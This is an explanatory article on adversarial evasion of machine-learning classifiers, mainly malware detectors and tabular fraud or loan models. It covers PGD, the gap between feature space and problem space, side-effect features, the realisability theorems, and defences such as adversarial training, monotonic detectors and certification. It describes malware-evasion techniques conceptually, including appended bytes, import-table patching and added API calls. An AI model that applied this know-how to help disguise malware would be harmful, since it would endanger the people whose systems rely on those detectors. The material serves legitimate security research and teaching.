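# When an attack on numerical features is an attack on a real object: tabular data and malware

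## How classifiers read objects as numbers, and how they are fooled

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "grant" and "refuse" for loan applications or "malicious" and "harmless" for software. Developers train it on examples whose class they already know, and it then classifies new inputs. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the earliest known evasion attacks to 1988 and cites work from 2004 that fooled spam filters.

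Much of the later research dealt with images, where the attacker edits the same pixels that the classifier receives. With financial records, network traffic and software, the classifier receives a list of numbers that describes the object, but the attacker has to change the object itself.

### Three rows that look alike

The table below shows two numbers from each of three rows. The loan and network figures are invented. The program figures come from a real file, which *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) uses as an example.

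| Object | Two of its numbers | How the numbers arise |
|---|---|---|
| Loan application | 12,000 and 0.22 | The applicant asks for an amount; the lender divides existing debt payments by income |
| Network connection | 1,840 and 50.2 | A monitor counts packets, then averages the bytes in each |
| Windows program | 321 and 13.12 | Software scans the file for readable strings, counts them and averages their length |

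Without the labels, nobody could tell whether a row of numbers describes a person's finances or a piece of software. Researchers treat such data alike. For example, the benchmark *TabularBench* (2024) uses one set of tests for loan requests with 28 features, botnet traffic (the communications of hijacked computers) with 756, and software with 24,222.

Turning a program into a row of numbers takes the most steps. Many malware researchers use EMBER, a public dataset and format for describing Windows programs. As *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) explains, extraction software analyzes each program without running it and produces 2,381 numbers. The software can compute some of these without parsing the file. For example, 256 of them count how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. For others, according to *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During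 Dataset Shifts* (2025), the software has to parse the file to read its header, its sections and the functions it imports from Windows. Researchers choose which columns to include, and their choices change over time. *EMBER2024* (2025) added columns on code signing, among others, so the same program now yields a different row.

A feature map converts an object into a list of numbers, called its feature vector, which a classifier receives in place of the object. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the map as a function φ that takes an object z and returns a vector x = φ(z). The objects (payments, connections, programs) make up the problem space. The feature space contains all feature vectors, including those that no real object produces. For example, no file has a vector that records zero strings but an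 average string length of 13.12 characters.

### An evasion with two numbers

Take an invented malware detector that looks at only two features. The first, x₁, is the share of the file that appears compressed or encrypted. The second, x₂, is the number of readable strings, in thousands. The detector computes a score

g = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 0.5

and reports malware when the score is zero or higher. This is a linear classifier: it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A malicious program with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.3 scores 2.7 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the detector flags it.

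Lowering x₁ to 0.75 and raising x₂ to 0.5 changes the score to 2.25 − 2.0 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the detector labels the program harmless.

The gradient of a score is the list of its slopes, one for each feature, and it points in the direction that raises the score fastest. For a linear classifier, the gradient equals the weights, here (3, −4), at every point. An attacker who wants a lower score moves the features in the opposite direction.

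An attacker needs fairly large changes to fool a model with two features, but tiny ones are enough when there are many. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a short calculation. Suppose a linear model has n features whose weights have an average size of m, and the attacker shifts every feature by a small amount ε in whichever direction helps. The score then moves by ε × m × n. With 2,381 features, an average weight size of 0.5 and a shift of 0.01, the score moves by about 12, although no single feature changes noticeably.

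### Searching with gradients

A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so an attacker usually takes a step, computes the gradient again and repeats. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes such a procedure. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and moves it a short way against the gradient. If the sample is then further from its starting point than a chosen maximum distance, the attacker moves it back to that limit. The search ends when further steps no longer improve the result.

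They aimed for the lowest score they could reach, because a defender can stop a sample that barely crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. They also added an optional term that draws the sample towards known harmless ones, because following the score alone can lead the search into regions with hardly any training data, where the score is a poor guide.

Some researchers had hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool than linear ones. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 partly on that assumption, and later used the gradient attack to show that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

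The best-known version today is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L) ).

The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. Taking the sign keeps only the direction for each feature, up or down, and α sets the step size. If a step leaves the permitted region, the projection Π returns the point to it.

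Suppose PGD attacks the two-number detector in steps of 0.05 and can move each feature by at most 0.15. Each step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.05, which reduces the score by 0.35, so the score falls from 1.0 to 0.65, then 0.30, then −0.05. After three steps the detector classifies the program as harmless. The projection would undo a fourth step because both features have already moved by 0.15.

A search like this can get stuck, so attackers usually repeat it from random starting points. Mądry and colleagues did so 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from experiments on images and does not rule out a rare point with much higher loss that the search misses. PGD has nonetheless become the standard benchmark attack, as *Adversarial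 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes.

### What a small change means

Defining the "permitted region" requires a measure of distance. Most tests use one of the Lp distances, which combine the changes in all the features into one number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the general form as the p-th root of the sum of the sizes of the changes, each raised to the power p.

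L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. The first evasion above changed x₁ by −0.15 and x₂ by +0.20, so its L2 distance is √(0.0225 + 0.04) = 0.25. L-infinity is the largest change to any one feature, which is 0.20 for the same evasion. The two can differ widely when inputs have many features. If an attacker alters each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the L2 distance is 1.0 but the L-infinity distance is only 0.01. The limit a test sets on either distance is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε.

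For images there was a good reason to insist on small distances. An attack is interesting only if the classifier's answer changes while the right answer stays the same, and a picture of a panda with invisible alterations is still a picture of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues based their limits on what a pixel is. Ordinary digital images store 256 brightness levels per pixel, so any change smaller than 1/255 of the range is lost, and a sensible classifier should not react to it. On handwritten digits they allowed a change of 0.25, because those pixels are in effect either ink or blank and people can still read the result. Even for images, distance is a rough measure, and Carlini and Wagner accept that no distance matches human perception perfectly.

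That reasoning does not automatically apply to other data. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that the size of a change may not matter at all for malware, because the altered program only has to stay malicious and evade detection, however different it looks. Tests on tabular data have still kept the distance limit. For example, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) applies a single limit of 0.5 to loan requests, botnet traffic, web addresses and hospital records, regardless of how much money or effort a change in each would take.

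### Scores, defences and proofs

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the desired answer. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Suppose a detector catches 950 of 1,000 malicious programs, and an attack then gets 570 of those 950 past it. The success rate is 60 percent. The detector still catches 380 programs, so its robust accuracy is 38 percent of all 1,000 programs, or 40 percent of the 950 it caught before the attack. Published figures are comparable only when they count the same inputs.

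Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities output by a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. An attack that fails may just be weak, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best attacker under the same rules.

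Adversarial hardening means training or retraining a model on attacked examples so that it resists them. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish three ways of doing it:

- adversarial training, which generates fresh attacks throughout the training process;
- adversarial retraining, which attacks the training set once, adds the results to it and trains the model again;
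- adversarial fine-tuning, which begins with ordinary training and finishes with a period on attacked examples only.

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as two nested searches. The inner search looks for the permitted change that most increases the model's error, and the outer search adjusts the model to keep that error low. This training can help a great deal against the attack it uses. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, a normally trained network misclassified 89.4 percent of inputs altered by a one-step gradient attack, while an adversarially trained network of the same kind misclassified 17.9 percent. Dyrmishi and colleagues put the computation for full adversarial training at 8 to 10 times that of normal training.

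Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the classifier's answer, which makes it stronger than any score from an attack. The two-number detector is simple enough to certify by hand. If neither feature may move by more than 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, from 1.0 to 0.3, so the program stays flagged. Neural networks are harder to certify. NIST lists two approaches for them: randomised smoothing, which evaluates predictions under added noise and tends to lower accuracy, and formal verification, which requires heavy computation. In either case, the proof covers only the stated set of changes.

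### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the model's gradients, so the attacker must have full access to the model. NIST calls this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to send queries and see the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, and the attacker often knows which features the model uses but not its weights.

An attacker can learn a lot about a detector just by querying it. If the two-number detector returns its score, an attacker can compare x₁ = 0.90 with x₁ = 0.91, see the score rise by 0.03 and conclude that the weight on x₁ is 3. If it returns only "malicious" or "harmless", the attacker can use a method described by Biggio and colleagues. They collect similar data, label it with the target's answers, train a substitute model on it and search for evasions of the substitute, hoping these also work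 on the original. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, because a model that withstands such an attacker will also withstand one who knows less.

Knowing the model does not give an attacker control over its input. An attacker who compares 0.90 with 0.91 has to submit two programs, and someone has to make the second one. Most research skips this step. Carlini and colleagues observe that work on evasion commonly assumes, often implicitly, that the attacker can edit the model's input features directly. That is roughly true for images, but for malware it can be hard even to work out what the features are.

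A feature-space attack edits the feature vector directly. A realisable attack produces a real object that the attacker can build and submit. When PGD turns (0.9, 0.3) into (0.75, 0.45), this shows only that the detector would misclassify a malicious program with those numbers, if one exists. Nobody has yet removed a compressed section or added a string, or checked that the program still runs.

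## When a change in the numbers can be carried out on the object

Pierazzi and colleagues give one condition that is sufficient for a realisable attack and another that is necessary. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) later revised this account in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, keeping both conditions, renaming one of the constraints and adding experiments on adversarial training.

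### Why the numbers do not lead back to an object

An attacker who has found a promising feature vector wants to invert the feature map to get an object with those features. Researchers call the difficulty of doing this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The map would be invertible if every vector corresponded to exactly one object, but feature maps rarely come close to this.

Many objects can have the same vector. If a detector only counts byte values, shuffling a program's bytes leaves all 256 counts unchanged, although the shuffled file will almost certainly not run. Other vectors match no object, such as one that records zero strings with an average length of 13.12. Shared vectors are not a problem for the attacker, who needs only one suitable object. But a vector is useless to the attacker, however well it scores, if no object has it or only harmless programs do.

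If the feature map is differentiable, the attacker does not need an inverse. A differentiable map has a slope at every point, so the attacker can calculate how a tiny change to the object shifts each feature. The attacker combines these slopes with the classifier's gradient to find directly how to change the object. This works for images because a neural network computes its internal features from the pixels in differentiable steps, so the attacker can calculate the gradient for each pixel.

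An attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes to a program, such as importing a tenth of a function. Changing one byte may barely affect the features, or it may stop the file from loading. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore treat the feature maps for software as neither invertible nor differentiable. The attacker has to change the program and extract its features again to see how they changed.

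Financial tables are easier in this respect. The loan amount column holds the figure on the application, and the debt ratio is debt payments divided by income. Anyone can work out which combinations of income and debt payments give a ratio of 0.15, but the applicant may be unable to achieve any of them.

### Rules for the numbers and rules for the object

Pierazzi and colleagues write a feature-space attack as a search for a change δ, with one entry per feature, that makes

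f(x + δ) as small as possible, subject to δ ⊨ Ω.

Here f is the highest score among the classes the attacker wants to avoid, minus the score of the class the attacker wants. For a malware detector with two classes, f is the malware score minus the harmless score, and the attack succeeds when f falls below zero. An attacker who wants a safety margin κ continues until f is below −κ.

Ω is the set of feature-space constraints, and δ ⊨ Ω means that the change δ satisfies all of them. These constraints may keep each pixel between 0 and 255, set lower and upper limits for each feature, or impose a perturbation budget by capping the Lp distance. For software, researchers often allow features to be added but not removed, because removing a function call could break the program.

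The attacker works on an object z. A transformation adds, removes or modifies something in the object to produce another object, and the attacker can chain several transformations into a sequence T that produces z′ = T(z). Pierazzi and colleagues require z′ to satisfy a set Γ of four problem-space constraints.

The *available transformations* come first. These are the changes the attacker can make automatically. One attacker may only be able to add bytes to the end of a file, while another can insert calls to operating-system functions.

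The second constraint, *preserved semantics*, requires that the altered object still do what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues count two programs as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in a chosen set. Xu and colleagues, for example, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files and ran the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, to confirm that the malicious network activity still took place. Such a check depends on the tests chosen, so a program can pass them all and still fail on a victim's machine.

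An altered object is *plausible* if a person who inspects it would take it for a normal one. Software can rarely check this. Quiring and colleagues, who disguised the authorship of source code, asked developers whether the altered code looked as if a human had written it. How much plausibility matters depends on whether anyone will inspect the object.

Finally, the object needs *robustness to preprocessing*. Defenders often clean their inputs before classifying them, for instance by compressing images or deleting code that never runs. Every expected cleaning step A must leave the altered object z′ unchanged, so A(z′) = z′. Grosse and colleagues fooled an Android detector by adding entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and the permissions it requests. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a defender can detect and remove permissions that the app never uses. Their formal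 condition is stricter than evasion requires, however, because an attack still works if cleaning removes part of the change and the program still scores below zero.

Cortellazzi and colleagues call this last constraint *absent artifacts*. The new name describes the problem with an attack that the original paper had already criticised. Rosenberg and colleagues made Windows malware call extra functions by patching the table a program uses to find its imported functions. Malware authors are known to use this trick, so the patch is a sign of malware even if no cleaning tool removes it.

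An attack can satisfy only some of the constraints. Kolosnjaji and colleagues added chosen bytes to the end of Windows programs. This preserves the program's semantics, because the malicious code runs as before, but a defender can undo the attack by cutting off redundant bytes.

The rules for changing the object determine the rules for changing the numbers. If an attacker can only add code, then a feature that counts imported functions cannot fall. Some rules for the object can't be expressed as rules for the numbers. For example, an attacker may want to keep a program about as large as harmless ones, but no feature-space constraint can require this if no feature measures size. The rules for the object, Γ, are therefore at least as strict as the rules for the numbers, Ω, provided that Ω was derived correctly.

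The reachable set contains all the feature vectors the attacker can produce from z:

R(z) = { φ(T(z)) : T(z) ⊨ Γ }.

A realisable attack exists exactly when R(z) contains a vector with f below zero. Nobody can write down R(z) for a real program, because that would mean listing every permissible change to the program. Instead, researchers who attack feature vectors search the set that Ω allows.

### Side effects

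Suppose an attacker wants to add a particular function call because the detector associates it with harmless software. The call needs valid parameters, and the code that supplies them may need further libraries. When the attacker merges this code into the program, some names may clash and need changing. Any of these steps can alter features the attacker did not intend to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and collect their changes in a vector η. The modified program then has the feature vector x + δ + η instead of the intended x + δ.

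In an invented example, a linear detector gives a malicious program a score of +1.2, where a negative score means harmless. The attacker finds two features that harmless programs often have, with weights of −0.8 and −0.7. Adding both in the feature values alone brings the score to −0.3. But the code that adds them to the program also needs a library that the detector associates with malware, with a weight of +0.5, so the real program scores +0.2 and the detector still flags it. The attacker then adds a second piece of code, which has a feature with a weight of −0.6 and a side effect of +0.1. The real program now scores −0.3, and the detector classifies it as harmless.

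| Program | Intended change | Side effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | +1.2 |
| Two features added on paper | −1.5 | ignored | −0.3 |
| Two features added in real code | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Second piece of code added as well | a further −0.6 | a further +0.1 | −0.3 |

The final program evades the detector with the same score as the attack calculated on the numbers alone, but it has a different feature vector and more added code.

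An attacker can prepare for side effects by aiming well below zero. All three features together give 1.2 − 2.1 = −0.9 before side effects, which add 0.6 and leave −0.3. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this shift with projection in numerical optimisation. Projection is easy in PGD because the permitted region is usually a simple box or ball, but the region of real objects has no formula and may consist of separate pieces.

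If the feature-space attack has found the lowest score that Ω allows, no real object can score lower, so the attacker's safety margin shrinks or at best stays the same when the attack is carried out on a real object. If the attack only just crosses the threshold, the margin can shrink or grow, because side effects do not follow the gradient and some of them lower the score further.

The same code can have different side effects in different programs. If the malware in the example already contains the library worth +0.5, its initial score of +1.2 includes that weight. Adding the first piece of code then lowers the score to −0.3, and the attacker doesn't need to add anything else.

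Side effects are hard to calculate in advance but can be measured. Pierazzi and colleagues insert each piece of code into an almost empty Android app, extract the features and subtract those the app had before. The remaining features are the intended one plus the side effects. With a linear detector, they can add up the weights of these features and discard any piece of code whose total moves the score towards malware. For a specific malicious app, they also ignore features it already has, since adding those changes nothing. The result is still an estimate, so they check the finished app again.

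Pierazzi and colleagues also went through published attacks and judged how far each one had side effects. The table gives a selection.

| What the attacker changes | Feature map differentiable | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of an image | yes | none |
| Noise in an audio recording | yes | none |
| Letters or words in a text | yes | none |
| Bytes added at the end of a Windows program | no | none |
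| Elements of a PDF file | no | almost none |
| Source code, rewritten to do the same work | no | almost none |
| JavaScript, rebuilt on the structure of harmless code | no | present |
| Android app, with code from other apps | no | present |

The Windows entry depends on the detector. Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked one that reads the raw bytes, where each added byte changes only its own position. If a detector instead used the share of each byte value in the file, the same edit would also lower the shares of values the attacker didn't add, because the file would be longer.

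### When no attack on the numbers means no attack on the object

The necessary condition links the two kinds of attack. A realisable attack on z exists only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω. In symbols:

if some T has T(z) ⊨ Γ and f(φ(T(z))) < 0, then some δ ⊨ Ω has f(x + δ) < 0.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove by contradiction that a real program can evade the detector only if a feature-space attack exists. Suppose no such attack exists, but a sequence T of transformations produces a real program that evades the detector. Each transformation shifts the feature vector, and the shifts add up to a total change δ†. The finished program has the vector x + δ†, and its score is below zero because it evades the detector. The program also satisfies the constraints Γ, which are at least as strict as Ω, so δ† satisfies Ω. That makes δ† a feature-space attack, which contradicts the assumption.

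The reachable vectors are a subset of those Ω allows. If a defender proves that no vector Ω allows evades the detector, then no reachable vector evades it either, and the defender does not need to examine any programs.

All of this assumes that Ω is no stricter than reality, and researchers can easily violate that assumption. Suppose a tester of the invented detector lets only one feature change. The best single change is worth −0.8 and leaves a score of +0.4, so the tester finds no attack. A real attacker isn't bound by that limit and can add both pieces of code, which lowers the score to −0.3 and evades detection.

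In one published test, Grosse and colleagues allowed at most 20 features to change. Sec-SVM, a hardened Android detector, spreads its weights evenly over many features so that an attacker has to change more of them. Pierazzi and colleagues built working apps that got past Sec-SVM, and they report that evading it takes changes to more than 50 features on average. A test with a cap of 20 would miss many of these evasions. Attackers have to respect a cap on the number of features only if something about the object enforces it.

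Side effects can also make the premise false. The proof adds up every shift in the vector, including unintended ones, so Ω must allow them. Suppose a tester lets the three useful features in the example appear and holds everything else fixed, which gives eight possible vectors. Four of these score below zero, but an attacker who has only the two pieces of code described above can't reach any of them, because the code's side effects always change other features too. The vector that this attacker can produce to evade the detector is not among the eight.

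In that case the tester still finds an attack, though the wrong one. With other weights, the tester would find no attack even though one exists. Suppose adding a piece of code lowers the score by 0.4 through the intended feature and by 0.9 through a side-effect feature. The real score falls from +1.2 to −0.1, but a tester who has frozen the side-effect feature calculates +0.8 and concludes that the program cannot evade detection.

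Constraints that are too loose are a smaller problem for the theorem, because the necessary condition stays true. But the condition then rarely rules anything out. For example, if every feature may take any value, almost every detector classifies some vector as harmless.

One remedy is to derive Ω from changes to real programs, as in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, from the European cybersecurity research project CONCORDIA. The researchers first attack real programs, then use a probabilistic model to translate what they learn about the changes into feature space, where they train the detector. They do not claim that this protects against every possible change, and they suggest repeating the process when new transformations appear. Until then, constraints learned from known transformations may exclude changes that an attacker can make with a new one.

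### When the reachable set holds no evasion

A feature-space attack is necessary for a real program to evade the detector, but it is not sufficient. In the example, if the attacker had only the first piece of code, the feature-space attack would score −0.3 and evade the detector, but the best real program would score +0.2 and be detected.

Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, a framework that generates artificial training data for malware detectors, makes this point formally. Let V(m) be all variants of a malicious program m that still do its work. The variants that the detector accepts as harmless form the set

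E(m, D) = { m′ ∈ V(m) : D(m′) = 0 },

where D is the detector and 0 means harmless. Nothing guarantees that E contains anything. If it is empty, every search fails, however long it runs. Rullo adds that even when it is not empty, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every combination of program, detector and search method.

V(m) only requires that the program keeps working. Also requiring plausibility and absent artifacts leaves a smaller set to search, which is more likely to contain no program that evades the detector. But Rullo's argument covers every conceivable detector, including a useless one that flags all files. It shows that attacks can be impossible, but not how often they are impossible against detectors that people would want to use.

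At least one serious design produces an empty set on purpose. In 2018 Incer and colleagues proposed a monotonic malware detector, in which adding a feature can raise the score or leave it unchanged but never lower it. An attacker who can only add features to a flagged program therefore cannot get it past the detector, even with side effects, as long as those also only add features. Such a detector could not have the weights of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 in the invented example.

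Pierazzi and colleagues note three drawbacks of this protection: somebody has to select the features by hand, the Windows version raised many false alarms, and its detection rate fell by 13 percent on average. They also leave open whether an attacker could start from a harmless app and add a minimal amount of malicious code. The guarantee does not cover that case because it applies only to additions to a program that the detector already flags.

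### When an attack on the numbers guarantees a real one

The sufficient condition has two parts. A feature-space attack must exist, and the attacker must be able to carry out every change that Ω allows:

for every δ ⊨ Ω, there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

If both hold, a realisable attack exists. Let δ be the change that succeeds in feature space. By the second part, some real object has exactly the vector x + δ, with no side effects, and satisfies all four problem-space constraints. The detector receives the same numbers from this object as in the feature-space attack, so it gives the same answer.

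Pierazzi and colleagues give a more constructive proof. They assume that, for each feature, the attacker has a transformation that changes it by any desired amount without changing the others. The attacker applies the transformation for each feature that needs changing, one after another, until the feature vector has the intended values.

They present this as another way of writing the second part, but it is a stronger condition. Suppose a network monitor records the number of packets, the total bytes and the average bytes per packet. A sender with full control over the traffic can produce any consistent combination of the three within wide limits, but cannot change the average without changing the count or the total. If Ω admits only consistent rows, the sender satisfies the condition as first stated but not the version in the proof. The theorem still holds, because the short argument above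 does not rely on changing one feature at a time. The first version is therefore the one to use for tables with linked columns.

Images come close to satisfying the condition, because someone who submits an image file can set each pixel independently. The values must still be rounded, so a brightness of 131.4 from a gradient search becomes 131. An attacker who has to present a physical object to a camera cannot set each pixel freely. Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. The colours had to be printable, and the pattern had to work when the wearer's head turned.

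Programs are far from satisfying this condition. Malware that encrypts files needs code for reading and encrypting them, so an attacker cannot delete that code even when the gradient favors removing it. An attacker can usually add a feature, but doing so adds other features too. The condition would hold by definition if Ω excluded every vector that no real program can produce, but the tester would first have to know which vectors real programs can produce, and finding that out is what makes the problem hard.

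The condition is also stronger than an attacker needs. It requires every permitted vector to be reachable, but a successful attack needs only one reachable vector with a score below zero. Pierazzi and colleagues justify the stronger requirement on the grounds that an attacker may never find a suitable transformation even if one exists, whereas an attacker who can make every change is sure to succeed. So their condition describes an ideal position for the attacker, and an attacker's failure to meet it is little evidence that the detector is safe. The final program in the invented example evades the detector although its author controls none of the features precisely.

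Attackers without that control have to search among real objects. In a problem-driven search, a term from Pierazzi and colleagues, the attacker makes random changes, watches the score and builds on the changes that help. Xu and colleagues did this with PDF files, using genetic programming, which recombines and mutates the more successful candidates. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker uses the gradient to choose feature changes, then looks for transformations that roughly produce them. Some attackers combine the two. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly picked the function call that brought the program closest to the direction given by the gradient.

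Often the attacker controls some features exactly and the rest hardly at all. Pierazzi and colleagues add a corollary: if the sufficient condition holds for a subset of the features, the attacker can search only that subset, and any evasion found there has a real counterpart. For example, a loan applicant can ask for 11,000 instead of 12,000. If no other column depends on the amount, the new row describes an application that the applicant can submit. If no amount changes the lender's answer, the applicant has to change columns that are harder to control.

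## Which numbers in a table an attacker can change

Some columns are harder for an attacker to change than others because different people and programs fill them in. A loan applicant types in the loan amount and can change it in seconds. The lender calculates the debt ratio, so to lower it the applicant has to pay off debts, earn more, or lie about their debts or income.

Researchers often simply label each column as fixed, meaning its value must stay the same during an attack, or mutable, meaning it may change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, gives blood group and date of birth as examples of fixed features. It classes features that would cost an attacker too much to change as fixed too, along with those that nobody can change. A person's real date of birth cannot change, but an applicant can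 type a different one on a form.

### Four kinds of column

It helps to ask who or what writes each number.

| Source of the number | Example | What an attacker must do to move it | Is editing the row already a real attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant types it | Loan amount | Type another value | Yes, unless somebody checks it |
| The attacker's behaviour produces it | Packets sent over a connection | Behave differently | No, but the attacker can often produce the edited value |
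| Someone else measures it | Size of a tumour | Change the thing itself, deceive whoever measures it, or break into the records | Only for someone who can write to the records |
| Software computes it from history or other columns | Average payment in the past month | Change what goes into the calculation, sometimes weeks ahead | No |

The row is itself the submitted object when the classifier takes the row's values directly from a form or file that the attacker fills in. The feature map then copies those values, so the attacker doesn't need to invert it. This can be true of some columns in a row and not others.

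Which numbers can be changed also depends on the attacker. An employee with write access to the lender's database can enter any value in any column, including the debt ratio. A tester therefore has to specify the attacker before deciding which columns are fixed.

Computed columns are common in fraud detection. Simonetto (2024) explains in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* that financial systems often calculate statistics over an account's past transactions, such as the smallest and the average amount in a given period. He worked with BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg that uses machine learning to hold suspicious transactions for manual inspection.

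Two columns can both be labeled "mutable" even though an attacker can change them in different ways. Suppose an account has made nine payments averaging 50 euros, and its owner now sends 1 euro. The minimum payment drops to 1, while the average falls only to 45.1. The owner can raise the average again with larger payments, but the minimum stays at 1 until that payment is too old to count.

### Hard cases

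Loan applicants enter their declared income themselves. If the lender decides on the form alone, typing 45,000 instead of 35,000 is a complete attack. If the lender checks with the employer or the tax office and uses their figure instead, the applicant has to forge a payslip, find an accomplice or earn more. Even when a false figure fools the classifier, the applicant gains nothing if the lender discovers the lie before paying out the loan.

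A payment amount seems easier to change, since anyone who can send 100 euros can usually send 101. Dyrmishi and colleagues illustrate the danger to tabular models with a fraud detector that accepts a fraudulent transaction after this change. But if the detector also uses the account's average payment, including the current one, the average changes too. For the account above, a tenth payment of 100 euros would bring the average to 55, and one of 101 euros would bring it to 55.1. A test that changes the amount but leaves the average at 55 describes a payment that nobody can make. The average is a side-effect feature, although here the tester can calculate the effect exactly.

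A customer cannot edit an account's age or the opening date from which software computes it. An attacker can still get an older account by opening one and waiting a year, or by taking over one that is already old. A test that starts from one row and freezes the age column, as most testers would, misses both options.

A patient has no comparable way to choose the measurements of a tumour. Changing them would take a swapped sample, a dishonest laboratory or access to the hospital's records. Somebody with access to the records might be able to change the diagnosis directly, without needing to fool the classifier.

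How freely an attacker can change a sensor reading depends on where the attacker is. Someone standing beside a thermometer can warm it to get roughly the reading they want. An attacker who controls the network between the thermometer and the classifier can replace the message with any value, because the message is the object they submit.

### Lying, gaming and real improvement

An applicant who wants a higher value in the income column can make up the figure, arrange for it to be higher, or actually earn more. The edited row looks the same in all three cases, but only some of them are evasion. If the applicant really earns more and can now repay the loan, approving the application has become the correct decision.

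In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study gaming, behaviour between lying and improving that breaks no rule but gives a person an unintended advantage. In their example, the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school might want to use it as a feature in admissions. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with unread books. The count is still correct, but their child is no better a student.

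Hardt and colleagues model this as a game with two players. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which answers +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The Contestant starts with a row x and may exchange it for another row y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses y to make

f(y) − c(x, y)

as large as possible. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so the Contestant changes the row only if that costs less than 2. The Jury wants its answer on the changed row to match the correct label of the original row, and it chooses f knowing how the Contestant will respond.

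Suppose each extra book costs 0.05 on this scale. A family will buy up to 39 books, for 1.95, but not 40. The school wants to admit children from homes that originally had at least 100 books. If it publishes a threshold of 100, every family that started with 61 or more will get in. If it publishes 139, only families that started with at least 100 will reach it. The school then makes no errors, but families that started with 100 to 138 books have to buy some they don't need.

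This remedy needs a good estimate of the cost of a change. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where that cost is the difference between a price for the new row and a price for the old one, as with the price of books. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

They also tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They used 15 features and assigned each a rough cost of changing it. Adding words had a cost of 0.1 per unit. Gaining followers had a cost of 1, and so did removing web addresses, because spam without its link loses its purpose. Another feature was the rating of the place under review, which a spammer does not set but can lower by posting about a lower-rated place, which fewer people visit. Even with a small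 amount of gaming and inaccurate cost estimates, the method classified more accurately than a standard linear classifier. However, the researchers only simulated the gaming, by calculating the best change to each feature vector without rewriting any reviews.

The model does not separate gaming from lying, since it treats a false book count as another change with a cost. It also leaves out improvement. If a child reads the extra books and becomes a better student, the Jury still has to match the label of the original row, so admitting the child counts as an error. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses this definition. Other work includes people who can also improve, such as *On Classification of Strategic Agents Who Can Both Game and Improve*, which *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) cites.

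### Who would attack a tumour record?

Early research on robust decision trees rarely made these distinctions. A decision tree classifies a row through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single column, such as whether blood sugar is above 120. A boosted ensemble adds the scores of many small trees.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, argue that attackers can compromise tree models as easily as neural networks. They point to fraud and malware detection as critical uses, but none of their datasets covers either. They scale every column from 0 to 1 and search for the smallest L-infinity distance at which the model answers wrongly. For a normally trained ensemble on the diabetes dataset, the average distance was 0.047, so changing each of the eight columns by less than 5 percent of its range was typically enough. Their robust training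 raised the average to 0.114.

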